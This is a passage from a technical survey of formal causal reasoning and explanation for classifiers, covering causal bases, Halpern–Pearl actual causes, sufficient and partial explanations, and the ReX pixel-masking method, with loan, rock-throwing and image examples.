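In De Lima and Lorini's main example, several people write a paper together. It is readable exactly if at least one of them invests a lot of time, and of high quality exactly if at least two do. A workshop accepts it exactly if it is readable. A prestigious conference accepts it only if it is of high quality, but may reject it even then. This last rule isn't equational, so it can be part of a causal base but not of a set of structural equations. Under the actual rules, one author who invests a lot of time is enough for the workshop to accept the paper. De Lima and Lorini then replace the workshop's rule with one that requires high quality, so that acceptance there takes two such authors.

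Plain □ is enough to define an abductive explanation λ of a fact φ, just as [∅] is in BCL:

AXp(λ, φ) = λ ∧ □(λ → φ) ∧ ⋀_{λ′⊂λ} ¬□(λ′ → φ)

Here λ′ stands for any shorter term made from λ's literals. Alice's rejection has two explanations, ¬male ∧ ¬owner and ¬male ∧ centre, the same two as in the BCL model without the impossible instances. De Lima and Lorini show that one can also test a term by adding its literals to the base, as long as φ is propositional and U contains every state. Adding them leaves the existing rules in place.

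Halpern and Pearl's actual cause requires removing rules as well. Roughly, λ is an actual cause of φ if resetting its variables by intervention would make φ false, perhaps with other variables held at their actual values, and no smaller part of λ would do. To test whether Alice's lack of property caused her rejection, we use the operations

π = −{owner ↔ ¬centre} + {owner ↔ ⊤}

and evaluate

□_π((¬male ∧ employed ∧ centre) → accept)

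The new base is Cπ = {accept ↔ (employed ∧ (male ∨ owner)), owner ↔ ⊤}. Since owner is true at every state with this base, the first rule makes accept true wherever employed is also true. The formula is therefore true, and her lack of property was a cause. The test is impossible with plain □, because no state with the original base has an owner living in the centre.

Plain □ can't express the effects of interventions, because knowing which facts are necessary doesn't determine what an intervention would do. Suppose the base contained centre ↔ ¬owner instead of owner ↔ ¬centre. The two rules are logically equivalent, so the same facts follow from both bases, and the same terms are abductive explanations. But moving Alice out of the centre gets her the loan only under the original rule. Under the reverse rule, the intervention replaces the rule for centre, and she still owns nothing.

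Sometimes the test also has to hold a variable fixed. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's arrives. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But if we set Suzy's throw to 0 and hold Billy's hit at its actual value of 0, the bottle stays intact, so De Lima and Lorini's definition counts her throw, but not Billy's, as a cause of the shattering.

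Removing rules doesn't require a separate intervention operator. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu et al., 2025) defines Halpern's version of actual cause using a Lewisian conditional. Closeness depends on facts as well as rules, so the closest states may include some that break a rule to preserve a fact. For example, a video game has a rule that pressing key 3 makes a character jump, and nobody is pressing a key. If the player pressed key 3, the character might jump, or the rule might fail and the character might stay where it is. If the player pressed it and the rule remained in force, the character would jump. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues identify such minimal changes to the rules with the "small miracles" that Lewis used to explain why ordinary counterfactuals don't backtrack.

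### Checking causal formulas by computer

Model checking means testing whether a formula is true in a model. Testing □_π φ by going through every state is impractical, because each atom and each possible rule doubles the number of states. De Lima and Lorini instead translate the problem into a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), a propositional formula whose variables have "for all" or "there is" in front of them. For each state the original formula refers to, the translation introduces a variable for every atom, representing whether the atom is true, and a variable for every rule, representing whether the rule is in the base.

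The operator □_π then becomes "for all values of the new state's variables, if that state is reachable by π, then φ". Each rule contributes one condition to reachability:

- If π removes the rule, the new base must not contain it.
- If π adds the rule, the new base must contain it and the new facts must satisfy it.
- Otherwise, the new base contains the rule exactly if the old one did, and the new facts must satisfy it if so.

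The QBF is at most polynomially longer than the original formula, so the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. De Lima and Lorini conjectured that it is also among the hardest problems in that class. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their own language of conditionals.

De Lima and Lorini's program converts the QBF into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a Boolean function. They ran it on a laptop with a 1.6 GHz dual-core processor to test whether one author's hard work and the choice of the workshop together form an abductive explanation of the paper's acceptance.

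| Authors | Atoms | States | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2¹² | 0.087 |
| 16 | 20 | 2²⁵ | 0.089 |
| 64 | 68 | 2⁷³ | 0.170 |
| 256 | 260 | 2²⁶⁵ | 5.324 |

These times are short for such large numbers of states, but the rules are simple and the formula uses only plain □. The formula for actual cause is much longer, since it lists every way of choosing other endogenous variables to hold fixed and every pair of values to give them. For a cause with one variable and k other endogenous variables, it has 2 × 3ᵏ alternatives, which is 162 for Suzy's throw and almost 7 billion if k is 20. The reported times are therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to find actual causes in a model with many variables.

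### Causes without causal models

Halpern and Pass define causes for any model that gives a truth value to counterfactuals. This is more general than the approach of Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues, who compute closeness from a base of rules. Halpern and Pass count A as a cause of B if both are true and there is a true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false. A must also be minimal. In the bottle example, A is Suzy's throw and C is the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit.

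Holding facts fixed can also separate the routes by which a cause acts. In another of their examples, an applicant's gender affects her salary and also how reliable the bank thinks she is, and both affect its loan decision. Someone who considers only the salary route legitimate can hold perceived reliability at its actual value and ask what difference gender makes through salary.

The definition depends on which statements may serve as C. If any statement is allowed, every true statement counts as a cause of every other. For example, if Alice has a job and the bank rejects her, the statement "Alice has a job or the bank accepts her" is true because she has a job. If that statement were still true but she had no job, the bank would have accepted her. Her job would therefore count as a cause of her rejection, although it only helped her.

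Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees with Halpern and Pearl's when C is suitably restricted. In acyclic causal models, C must be a conjunction of statements such as "centre = 1". In Lewis-style structures whose ordering matches an acyclic model in the way described above, C may also include one kind of disjunction, which states that the variables in the proposed cause have either their actual values or one particular set of alternative values.

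Beth's application shows why the disjunction is needed. In the two-layer model, her unemployment and her sex together are an actual cause of her rejection, because an employed man would have got the loan. But the definition requires only that "she is an unemployed woman" be false, and changing either value is enough for that. So, as with Lorini's counterfactual explanations, she may still be rejected in the closest worlds. Holding fixed "she is an unemployed woman or an employed man" means that both values must change.

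Similar theorems hold for explanations, which Halpern and Pass define relative to a set of states instead of a set of contexts. Their definition gives the same explanations as Halpern and Pearl's if C meets the same restrictions and the states match the contexts.

These results preserve verdicts about causes and explanations that assign values to variables, but not every counterfactual. Suppose X can be 0, 1 or 2, its actual value is 0, and Y = X. To apply their definition to causal models, Halpern and Pass count "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" as true because some non-zero value of X makes Y equal to 1. "If X were not 0, Y would be 2" is true for the same reason. No structure whose ordering matches this model can make both true, because Y would have to equal both 1 and 2 in the same closest worlds. Halpern and Pass admit that their reading of negated antecedents in causal models seems ad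 hoc.

Giving up the equations lets one ask about more kinds of cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition requires a cause to be a conjunction of statements about the values of variables. The new definition also allows statements containing "or", counterfactuals, and beliefs as causes. For example, a person's belief that a vaccine works can be a cause of her taking it, provided the model specifies what she would have done without that belief.

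The definition also permits backtracking. Suppose the closest world to the one in which both children throw is one in which neither does. Then if Billy hadn't thrown, Suzy wouldn't have either and the bottle would be intact, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. Adding the actual context to C rules this out. The verdict depends on an ordering of worlds that somebody has to supply, whereas in a causal model the equations determine what would have happened.

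Sometimes the two definitions disagree and it isn't clear which is right. Bob can defuse a bomb by entering a 100-digit code, but he runs away and the bomb explodes. Halpern and Pearl's definition makes his running away a cause, because he could have entered a code that would have prevented the explosion. If C cannot contain disjunctions, Halpern and Pass's definition considers what he would have entered had he stayed, so his running away is a cause only if he knew the code. That seems more reasonable for 100 digits. But if the code has a single digit and Bob can try several times, Halpern and Pearl's answer seems better even if he doesn't know the code. Halpern and Pass are exploring whether to allow only disjunctions whose alternatives are normal in some suitable sense.

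## Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation applied to classifiers

Halpern simplified the definition of cause that he and Pearl had developed, and used it to define explanation. Chockler and Halpern apply this definition of explanation to classifiers. An explanation of a decision is then a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision in every context under consideration and has some part in causing it.

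### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause exists in three versions. Chockler and Halpern use the third, which Halpern (2015) introduced in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suppose that X, a set of one or more variables, has the values x in the context u. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
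- AC2: There are new values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w makes φ false. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

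In the two-layer model of the bank, W makes no difference, because a feature that nobody changes keeps its value anyway. Alice's rejection therefore has two actual causes, her sex and her lack of property. Beth's rejection also has two, but each is a pair of values. One pair is her unemployment and her sex, and the other is her unemployment and her lack of property. Each value in a pair is *part* of a cause.

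W matters when variables affect one another, as they do when Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the bottle. Let ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their hits, and BS for the bottle's shattering. The context determines who throws, and the other equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

The second equation encodes that Suzy's rock arrives first. (Chockler and Halpern print it as BH = BT ∧ ¬BH, which must be a typo, since it would make Billy's hit depend on itself.) The table shows what happens when both children throw.

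| Intervention | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, BH ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As before, Suzy's throw fails the but-for test but counts as a cause once we hold BH at its actual value of 0. We hold it there because Billy's rock would hit the bottle if Suzy didn't throw, but in fact it never did. Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause, because whatever we hold at its actual value, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle when he doesn't throw.

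Which events count as actual causes depends on the variables in the model. If the model includes only the throws and the shattering, with the equation BS = ST ∨ BT, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and the only actual cause is their two throws together. A two-layer model of a neural network likewise leaves out the internal steps that might show one feature pre-empting another.

The two earlier versions of the definition let W take values other than its actual ones, subject to further conditions. Under these versions, Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the outcome would have depended on it if Billy hadn't thrown. Allowing such changes can give strange results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. On the earlier versions, each of A's voters is a cause of A's victory, and B's voters are not. But if the ballot also lists a candidate C, for whom nobody votes, B's voters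 become causes too. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, A would lead C by 9 to 8, and either of B's voters could produce a tie by switching to C. The third version excludes this possibility because those eight people did not in fact vote for C. Halpern works through many such examples, but he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the right one. He thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

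Chockler and Halpern's later wording of AC3 differs slightly from Halpern's, which matters when features, such as pixels, can have more than two values. Halpern requires that no smaller part of X could change the outcome, whatever new values it is given. Chockler and Halpern require only that no smaller part could change it when given the same new values x′. In the three-way election, eight of A's voters and one of B's could stop A from winning by all switching to C, and no smaller group of them could do so by switching to C. Under Chockler and Halpern's wording, these nine votes are an actual cause, so B's voter is part of a cause. Under Halpern's, they are not, because the eight could have defeated A on their own by switching to B. The two wordings agree for the bank's yes-or-no features.

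### From causes to explanations

An actual cause need not guarantee the outcome. Alice's sex is an actual cause of her rejection, yet the bank accepts women who have both a job and a property. Halpern's notion of a sufficient cause adds a guarantee. In Chockler and Halpern's statement of it, X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) if:

- SC1: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u), as in AC1.
- SC2: At least one value in X = x is part of an actual cause. That is, for some X₁ = x₁ in X = x there is a conjunction Y = y, possibly empty, such that X₁ = x₁ ∧ Y = y is an actual cause of φ in (M, u).
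- SC3: Setting X to x makes φ true in every context. In symbols, (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for all contexts u′.
- SC4: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies SC1 to SC3.

Alice's sex and lack of property together meet all four conditions. Each is an actual cause of her rejection, and the two form a smallest sufficient set.

SC2 is needed to rule out Billy's throw when both children throw and his rock misses. The bottle shatters, and it would shatter in any context in which we made Billy throw, so his throw satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4. It fails SC2 because it is not part of an actual cause.

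An explanation is a sufficient cause relative to a set K of contexts. X = x explains φ relative to K if:

- EX1: X = x satisfies SC2 in every context in K where X = x and φ are both true. In addition, (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′ in K.
- EX2: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies EX1.
- EX3: X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

If K contains all sixteen contexts of the bank's model, rejection has two explanations: having no job, and being neither male nor an owner. Only the second is true of Alice. EX3 requires only that an explanation hold in some context in K, so an explanation of Alice's rejection must also be true of her.

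### The earlier definition of explanation

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2005, had defined explanation differently. There K is the set of contexts that the person asking considers possible, and X = x explains φ relative to K if:

- φ is true in every context in K.
- In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a cause of φ, apart from any unnecessary conjuncts.
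- No smaller part of X satisfies the second condition.
- X = x is true in some context in K and false in another.

The last condition means that an explanation must tell a person something they don't already know. If somebody already knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years, mentioning his job doesn't explain his lung cancer to them. Some events therefore have no explanation for some people. Suppose a clerk knows the bank's rule and that Alice has a job and was unsuccessful. The clerk can deduce that she is neither male nor an owner, so an explanation has nothing left to tell the clerk.

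The older definition used the 2005 version of cause, which allows W to take non-actual values. It also had no counterpart to SC3. It required X = x to be a cause in every context where X = x is true, but it did not require that setting X to x would produce φ in the remaining contexts.

Dropping the last condition, which requires an explanation to be new information, suits classifiers because Alice knows everything on her own form but doesn't know the rule. Halpern and Pearl's general definition does allow for uncertainty about the causal model. In it, K contains pairs of a model and a context, and an explanation may include a formula that describes the model. But the last condition still applies to X = x, so it excludes every fact about Alice's form that she already knows. Under EX1 to EX3 alone, an explanation can consist of facts she already knows, and she learns that they guarantee her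 rejection.

### When sufficiency is enough

SC2 is the hardest clause to check, because it requires a search for actual causes. Theorem 1 of Chockler and Halpern states when one can skip it. If the following conditions hold, any set of feature values that satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4 also satisfies SC2:

- The features are causally independent.
- Every combination of feature values occurs in some context.
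- The features include every variable that directly affects the outcome.
- Some combination of feature values makes φ false.

The proof starts from a smallest set Y of features whose change would make φ false. Y must contain a feature from X. Otherwise the change would leave X at its actual values, which guarantee φ by SC3. Y is also an actual cause, because changing Y makes φ false and changing only part of it does not. Holding other features at their actual values makes no difference, since the features are independent and keep those values anyway. So some feature in X belongs to an actual cause, as SC2 requires.

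For Alice, X contains her sex and her lack of property. The two smallest changes that would get her the loan each alter one of these.

The theorem applies to every two-layer model whose context can produce any instance, provided that the classifier doesn't give all instances the same label. It doesn't apply to the bottle example, where the hits depend on the throws. A simpler exception in the same paper has a variable A that copies B, and an outcome that is 1 if either of them is 1. When all three are 1, setting A to 1 guarantees the outcome. But B alone is an actual cause, because setting B to 0 also changes A and the outcome to 0. Setting A to 0 leaves B and the outcome at 1, so A is neither a cause nor part of one.

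For a classifier with independent features, the causal definition reduces to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision throughout K. Finding such a set exactly is still computationally hard. Chockler and Halpern consider brute force infeasible for all but very small images. Existing tools approximate the answer by masking parts of the image.

### Partial explanations

Few sets of pixels guarantee a label in absolutely every context. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define partial explanations, using a probability distribution over contexts. X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) relative to K if:

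- Among the contexts in K where X = x and φ are both true, the probability that X = x satisfies SC2 is at least α.
- The probability that setting X to x makes φ true, over all contexts in K, is at least β.
- No smaller part of X reaches the same α and β.
- X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

Roughly, α measures how often the explanation is causally relevant, and β measures how reliably it produces the decision. Halpern and Pearl's older measure was a single number that corresponds to α. In their example, Victoria is tanned after a holiday in the Canary Islands, but she may have got her tan at a salon. If, given her holiday and her tan, the probability that it was sunny in the Canary Islands is 0.9, then the holiday is a partial explanation of her tan with goodness 0.9.

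The figures below come from applying Chockler and Halpern's definition to the bank's rule, with all sixteen instances equally likely. Chockler and Halpern don't discuss loans themselves. The candidate explanation is "not male". Six of the eight women are unsuccessful, and they form three pairs whose members differ only in address.

| Women whom the bank rejects | Instances | Smallest changes that lead to acceptance | Is "not male" part of a cause? |
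|---|---|---|---|
| job, no property | 2 | sex; ownership | yes |
| no job, no property | 2 | employment and sex; employment and ownership | yes |
| no job, property | 2 | employment | no |

"Not male" is part of a cause in four of these six instances, so α = 4/6 = 2/3. To find β, we set male to 0 in all sixteen contexts. The bank then rejects all but the four that have both a job and a property, so β = 12/16 = 3/4.

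For "not male and not an owner", only the first two rows apply. Being female is part of a cause in all four instances, so α = 1. Setting both features to 0 leads to rejection in all sixteen contexts, so β = 1. With goodness (1, 1), this is a full explanation.

Alice's address has a β of 10/16 = 5/8, even though the bank ignores it, because the bank rejects ten of the sixteen instances and fixing the address doesn't change that proportion. A candidate can therefore have a fairly high β merely because the decision is common. The address's α is 0, since living in the centre is never part of a cause.

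Theorem 1 has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations, because a candidate might meet the two probability conditions in different contexts. Chockler and Halpern construct an image classifier to show how much α and β can differ. Each pixel is 0 or 1, and the label depends almost entirely on whether the number of 0s after the first pixel is even. The first pixel matters only when all the others are 1. Suppose ten pixels follow the first, the probability that an even number of them are 0 is 0.9, and the patterns with an even number of 0s are equally likely. Then "the first pixel is 0" has a β of 0.9 for the label associated with an even number of 0s, but an α of 1/512. Chockler and Halpern admit that the example is contrived.

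### Must the explanation itself contain a cause?

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) applied Halpern's ideas to classifiers before Chockler and Halpern did. Mothilal and colleagues wanted to compare attribution tools such as LIME and SHAP, which score the importance of every feature, with counterfactual tools, which look for small changes to the input that alter the output. They used α to measure necessity and β to measure sufficiency, and argued that a good explanation needs both.

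They tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient for the output, using three income and credit datasets, and found that often they were neither. On two of the datasets, the researchers found more ways to alter the output by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. In a hospital model with over 200 features, LIME gave most importance to patients' main complaints, SHAP to demographic features and a counterfactual tool to information from triage. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that such tools still use different definitions of an explanation.

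Chockler and Halpern agree with much of this analysis but point out that Mothilal and colleagues changed Halpern's definition. Halpern requires that some value in the explanation be *part* of an actual cause, and the rest of that cause may lie outside the explanation. Mothilal and colleagues require that some subset of the explanation be an actual cause by itself.

The two definitions give different results for an election in which A, B and C can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to elect the candidate. Under Halpern's definition, each person's vote is an explanation of the victory by itself. If A and C voted, for example, the actual cause is their two votes together, and A's vote is part of it. Under the definition that Mothilal and colleagues use, A's vote is not an explanation, because there are contexts in which no subset of it is an actual cause. Only the three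 votes together are an explanation. Suppose the eight combinations of voting and abstaining are equally likely. A votes in four of them, but A's vote is decisive by itself in just one, so α for A's vote is 1/4 under their definition and 1 under Halpern's.

Chockler and Halpern find the stricter result unintuitive and think it suits images even less. A classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Each of these seems an acceptable explanation of the label "cat", but only all three together would satisfy the definition of Mothilal and colleagues.

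The election is a counterexample only if one reads "cause" as a but-for cause or in Halpern's 2015 sense. As printed, Mothilal and colleagues' definition of cause lets the other features take non-actual values, as the earlier versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition do. We may then suppose that B and C abstained, which makes A's vote a cause. Chockler and Halpern treat the wording as an oversight, since Mothilal and colleagues mostly work with but-for causes.

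On that reading, the stricter clause has mixed results in the bank example. Beth's unemployment fully explains her rejection under Halpern's definition, but getting a job would not get her a loan. Under the stricter definition, her explanations are her unemployment with her sex and her unemployment with her lack of property. Changing both facts in either one would get her accepted, so these explanations are more useful if she wants to know what would have to be different. The stricter definition works less well for Alice. "Not male and not an owner" no longer explains her rejection, because it also describes women without jobs, whom the bank would reject even if they were men with property. To exclude those women, the explanation must also include the fact that Alice has a job, which only helped her application.

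Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 2 implies that, for a classifier with independent features, SC2 holds whenever changing only the explanation's own features could alter the output. The stricter α therefore never exceeds Halpern's. For "not male" it is 1/3 instead of 2/3, and for "not male and not an owner" it is 1/2 instead of 1.

The but-for test misses some causes when features affect one another. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two coupled pixels with separate power supplies. Turning on the first pixel turns off the second, even if the second has power, and the classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. The example has the same structure as the stone-throwing model, with the first pixel as Suzy's rock and the second as Billy's. If both have power, cutting power to the first lets the second light up, so the label stays the same and powering the first is not a but-for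 cause. But if the second pixel is held off, as it actually was, cutting power to the first changes the label, so powering the first is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition. According to Chockler and Halpern, existing tools would also identify the first pixel, but only because they ignore the coupling.

### Explaining absences and rare events

The examples so far mostly concern something present, such as a cat. It's less obvious which pixels explain an absence, as when a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition needs no change to cover this case. The explanation's pixels must make "no tumour" very likely whatever the rest of the image contains, and at least one of them must belong to a minimal set of pixels that, if changed, would change the label to "tumour".

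But because tumours are rare, explanations are too easy to find. In scans of the general population, a single pixel can have a high α and a high β. Its β is high because the classifier labels nearly every scan "no tumour". Its α is high if the pixel lies where a tumour could appear, since changing it along with its neighbours would make one seem to be there. Yet nobody would accept one grey pixel as the reason to believe a patient has no tumour. Alice's address also had a β of 5/8 because the label was common, but its α of 0 showed that it was a poor explanation.

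Chockler and Halpern propose to take the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and to require values of α and β very close to 1. Suppose, for example, that a brain tumour can appear at nine sites, that no one has more than one, and that the classifier is always right. If one person in a thousand has a tumour, β is at least 0.999 before we fix any pixel. But suppose half of the suspected patients have one, with 60% of these tumours at one site and 5% at each of the other eight. Fixing healthy values at the main site alone then gives β = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Each further site adds 0.025, so β reaches 0.99 only when we fix healthy values at all nine.

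The threshold therefore determines how much of the brain the explanation covers. With a β of 0.8, the explanation consists of the main site only, much as a radiologist might point to the most suspicious region and say why it is harmless. Chockler and Halpern mention two other ways to get a manageable explanation. One is to restrict K to images in which every unsuspicious region is blank. The other is to use knowledge of the subject, such as a minimum tumour size, which would allow the explanation to cite a "net" of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them.

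The net relies on a fact about tumours, whereas EX1 is about the classifier's output. An image could have healthy values at every pixel of the net and still have a strange pattern in the gaps, which the network labels "tumour". The net is an explanation of the output only if K excludes such images or the network never makes this mistake.

In 2024, Chockler and Halpern knew of no tool that could explain an absence, such as the output "no tumour" for a brain image. The available tools rank an image's pixels by importance and add them to the explanation in that order. The pixels have no obvious ranking for "no tumour", because a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain.

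### Who should choose the contexts

Choosing a different K can change an explanation as much as choosing a different definition can. The table applies EX1–EX3 to Alice's rejection with four different sets of contexts and lists only explanations that are true of her.

| Contexts in K | Explanations of Alice's rejection |
|---|---|
| all sixteen | not male and not an owner |
| only applicants without property | not male |
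| only women | not an owner |
| only Alice's own | not male; not an owner |

The third row should worry anyone who suspects discrimination. If the bank compares Alice only with other women, her lack of property guarantees her rejection, so the explanation no longer includes her sex. The bank has said nothing false, and it could defend its choice of K as a comparison of similar applicants. In the last row, K is so small that sufficiency is trivial, and each actual cause of her rejection is an explanation by itself.

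Researchers differ on who determines K. In Halpern and Pearl's older definition, it represents what the person asking considers possible. Chockler and Halpern also let the person asking restrict it, though in the tumour example the restriction depends on medical knowledge that a patient is unlikely to have. Mothilal and colleagues consider every possible input in their formal definition, but they interpret LIME as estimating sufficiency from random samples near the actual input. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) take K to be all the images that can be made by masking parts of the original, and treat them as equally likely. Whoever designs or configures such a tool therefore chooses K for everyone who uses it.

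The person asking for an explanation has a good claim to choose K, since K determines which alternatives the answer rules out. A radiologist who wants to know why a suspected patient's scan is clear does not need an explanation that covers the healthy population. But applicants seldom know enough about a bank's customers to specify a set of contexts or its probabilities. The bank does know enough, but it may prefer an explanation that hides something. At the least, whoever gives an explanation should state the K it uses, because "you own no property" means something different if the comparison includes men.

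Alice can also ask for the actual causes of her rejection. AC1 to AC3 refer only to her own context and to interventions on it, so they don't depend on K. Her sex therefore remains among the actual causes whichever contexts the bank prefers.

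## Explaining image classifiers by masking pixels

Even a picture of 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible instances, far too many to check each one as the sixteen in the loan example were. Chockler and colleagues make the structural account usable on photographs by considering only interventions that hide parts of the picture.

### Visible and masked pixels

Their causal model describes one classifier and one picture. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a preset masking value, such as black, replaces it. The output variable O is 1 if the classifier gives the resulting picture the same label as the original, and 0 otherwise. This is still a two-layer model, because masking one pixel doesn't change the others. Every pixel is visible in the context u₁ and masked in the context u₀.

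Kelly and Chockler use this model to define several kinds of explanation. In each case E is a set of pixels, and no smaller part of E meets the same condition:

- E is a *single-context sufficient explanation* if (M, u₀) ⊨ [E ← 1](O = 1). Restoring E to a fully masked picture brings back the label.
- E is a *necessary explanation* if (M, u₁) ⊨ [E ← 0](O = 0). Masking E in the original picture changes the label.
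- E is a *multi-context sufficient explanation* if (M, u) ⊨ [E ← 1](O = 1) for every context u in a set K.
- E is a *complete explanation* if it is both sufficient and necessary.

For example, suppose a picture of a ladybug has only three parts, a, b and c, and a classifier labels its eight maskings as follows. (An eft is a young newt.)

| Visible parts | Label | O |
|---|---|---|
| none | other | 0 |
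| a | ladybug | 1 |
| b | other | 0 |
| c | other | 0 |
| a, b | eft | 0 |
| a, c | ladybug | 1 |
| b, c | other | 0 |
| a, b, c | ladybug | 1 |

Part a is the only single-context sufficient explanation. Parts a and c are each necessary explanations, since masking either one in the full picture changes the label. Part a is therefore also a complete explanation. But if K contains all eight maskings, a is no longer sufficient, because the label changes when b is also visible. The only multi-context explanation is a and c together.

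If K includes the fully masked picture, every multi-context explanation contains a single-context one, as {a, c} contains {a}. A set that passes several tests also passes the test on the fully masked picture, and some smallest part of it is enough for that test alone. (Kelly and Chockler's Lemma 4.2 has the inclusion the other way round, which must be a slip. No single-context explanation in this example contains both a and c.)

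The definitions allow a classifier to give the fully masked picture the same label as the original. The single-context explanation is then the empty set, because no pixel has to be visible for the classifier to assign that label.

### When more of the picture changes the label

The example is based on a real case. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of its pixels that gets the same label when the rest are masked. When they revealed a few more pixels (10 according to their caption, 20 according to their text), the label changed to "eft". With the whole photograph revealed, the label is "ladybug" again.

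Here, a classifier is monotone if revealing more of a picture never loses the original label. The ladybug example shows that ResNet50 is not monotone. Calling a set of pixels sufficient therefore means only that they produce the label when all the others are masked, which is the result of a single intervention. A radiologist who learns that one region of a scan is enough for the label "tumour" will probably assume that the rest of the scan makes no difference, which may be false.

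In Chockler and Halpern's definition, sufficiency has the stronger meaning if K is large, because the label must then stay the same in every context in K. Chockler and colleagues considered requiring the label to stay the same whatever values the remaining pixels take, but decided against it because they think it gives much less intuitive explanations of images. They cite the results of Anchors, a 2018 tool that works in a similar way. This may justify computing the weaker kind of explanation, but not interpreting the result as the stronger kind.

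Without monotonicity, a sufficient explanation can also share no pixels with a necessary one, like a and c in the example. But if K contains all the partial maskings, a multi-context explanation shares a pixel with every necessary explanation, just as an abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one.

Checking that an explanation is minimal also becomes harder. Dropping features one at a time, as in Liu and Lorini's logic, is no longer enough, because masking one visible pixel might change the label and masking ten more might restore it. In principle, every subset of the visible pixels must be tested. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete for every kind of explanation defined above, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely.

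### Responsibility and the ReX algorithm

Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, approximates single-context explanations. It ranks pixels by their *degree of responsibility*. If the smallest single-context explanation that contains a pixel has k pixels, the pixel's responsibility is 1/k, so a pixel that needs 1,999 others to produce the label scores 1/2,000. A pixel that belongs to no explanation scores 0. In the three-part example, a scores 1 because it produces the label alone. Masking c changes the label of the full picture, but c still scores 0 because responsibility measures what a pixel contributes to a masked picture.

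Exact responsibilities are as hard to compute as exact explanations, so ReX begins with large regions:

1. It divides the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. It runs the classifier on combinations of visible and masked rectangles. There are sixteen, or fourteen without the original picture and the fully masked one.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility. A rectangle that preserves the label alone gets 1, and one that needs a partner gets ½.
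4. It divides the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while dividing the other, then swaps them. It stops when a piece has fewer than ten pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility.
5. It shares each piece's responsibility equally among its pixels. It then starts again from a new random division, 20 times by default, and averages the results.
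6. It ranks the pixels and restores them to a fully masked picture, highest first, until the classifier returns the original label. The visible pixels are the explanation.

(The pseudocode for step 3 doesn't match the definition. As described, it counts how many other rectangles one must mask before masking this one changes the label. In the paper's example, the label depends on both rectangles in the left half of the picture. Masking either one in the original already changes the label, so the count is 0 and each would get a responsibility of 1. The definition and the paper's discussion of the example both give ½.)

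One picture in Chockler and colleagues' paper shows a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. After one random division of the image, the map of responsibilities is crude. Later rounds produce two peaks, one on either side of the person, and by the hundredth round the higher peak is around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone is enough for the classifier to output the label "bus", but the front tyre is enough only when combined with a tiny piece of the rear one.

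ReX approximates in several ways. Its ranking depends on where the random divisions fall, so it averages over many of them. It also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles, so it can miss an important pixel surrounded by pixels that don't matter. Chockler and colleagues say that this could happen, especially in images altered to fool a classifier, but that they haven't seen it in practice. By default, ReX follows up only the smallest successful combination at each stage. Step 6 may also include pixels that the explanation doesn't need, so the result may not be minimal, but it is always sufficient in the single-context sense because ReX has tested it on the classifier. With these approximations, the number of times ReX runs the classifier grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

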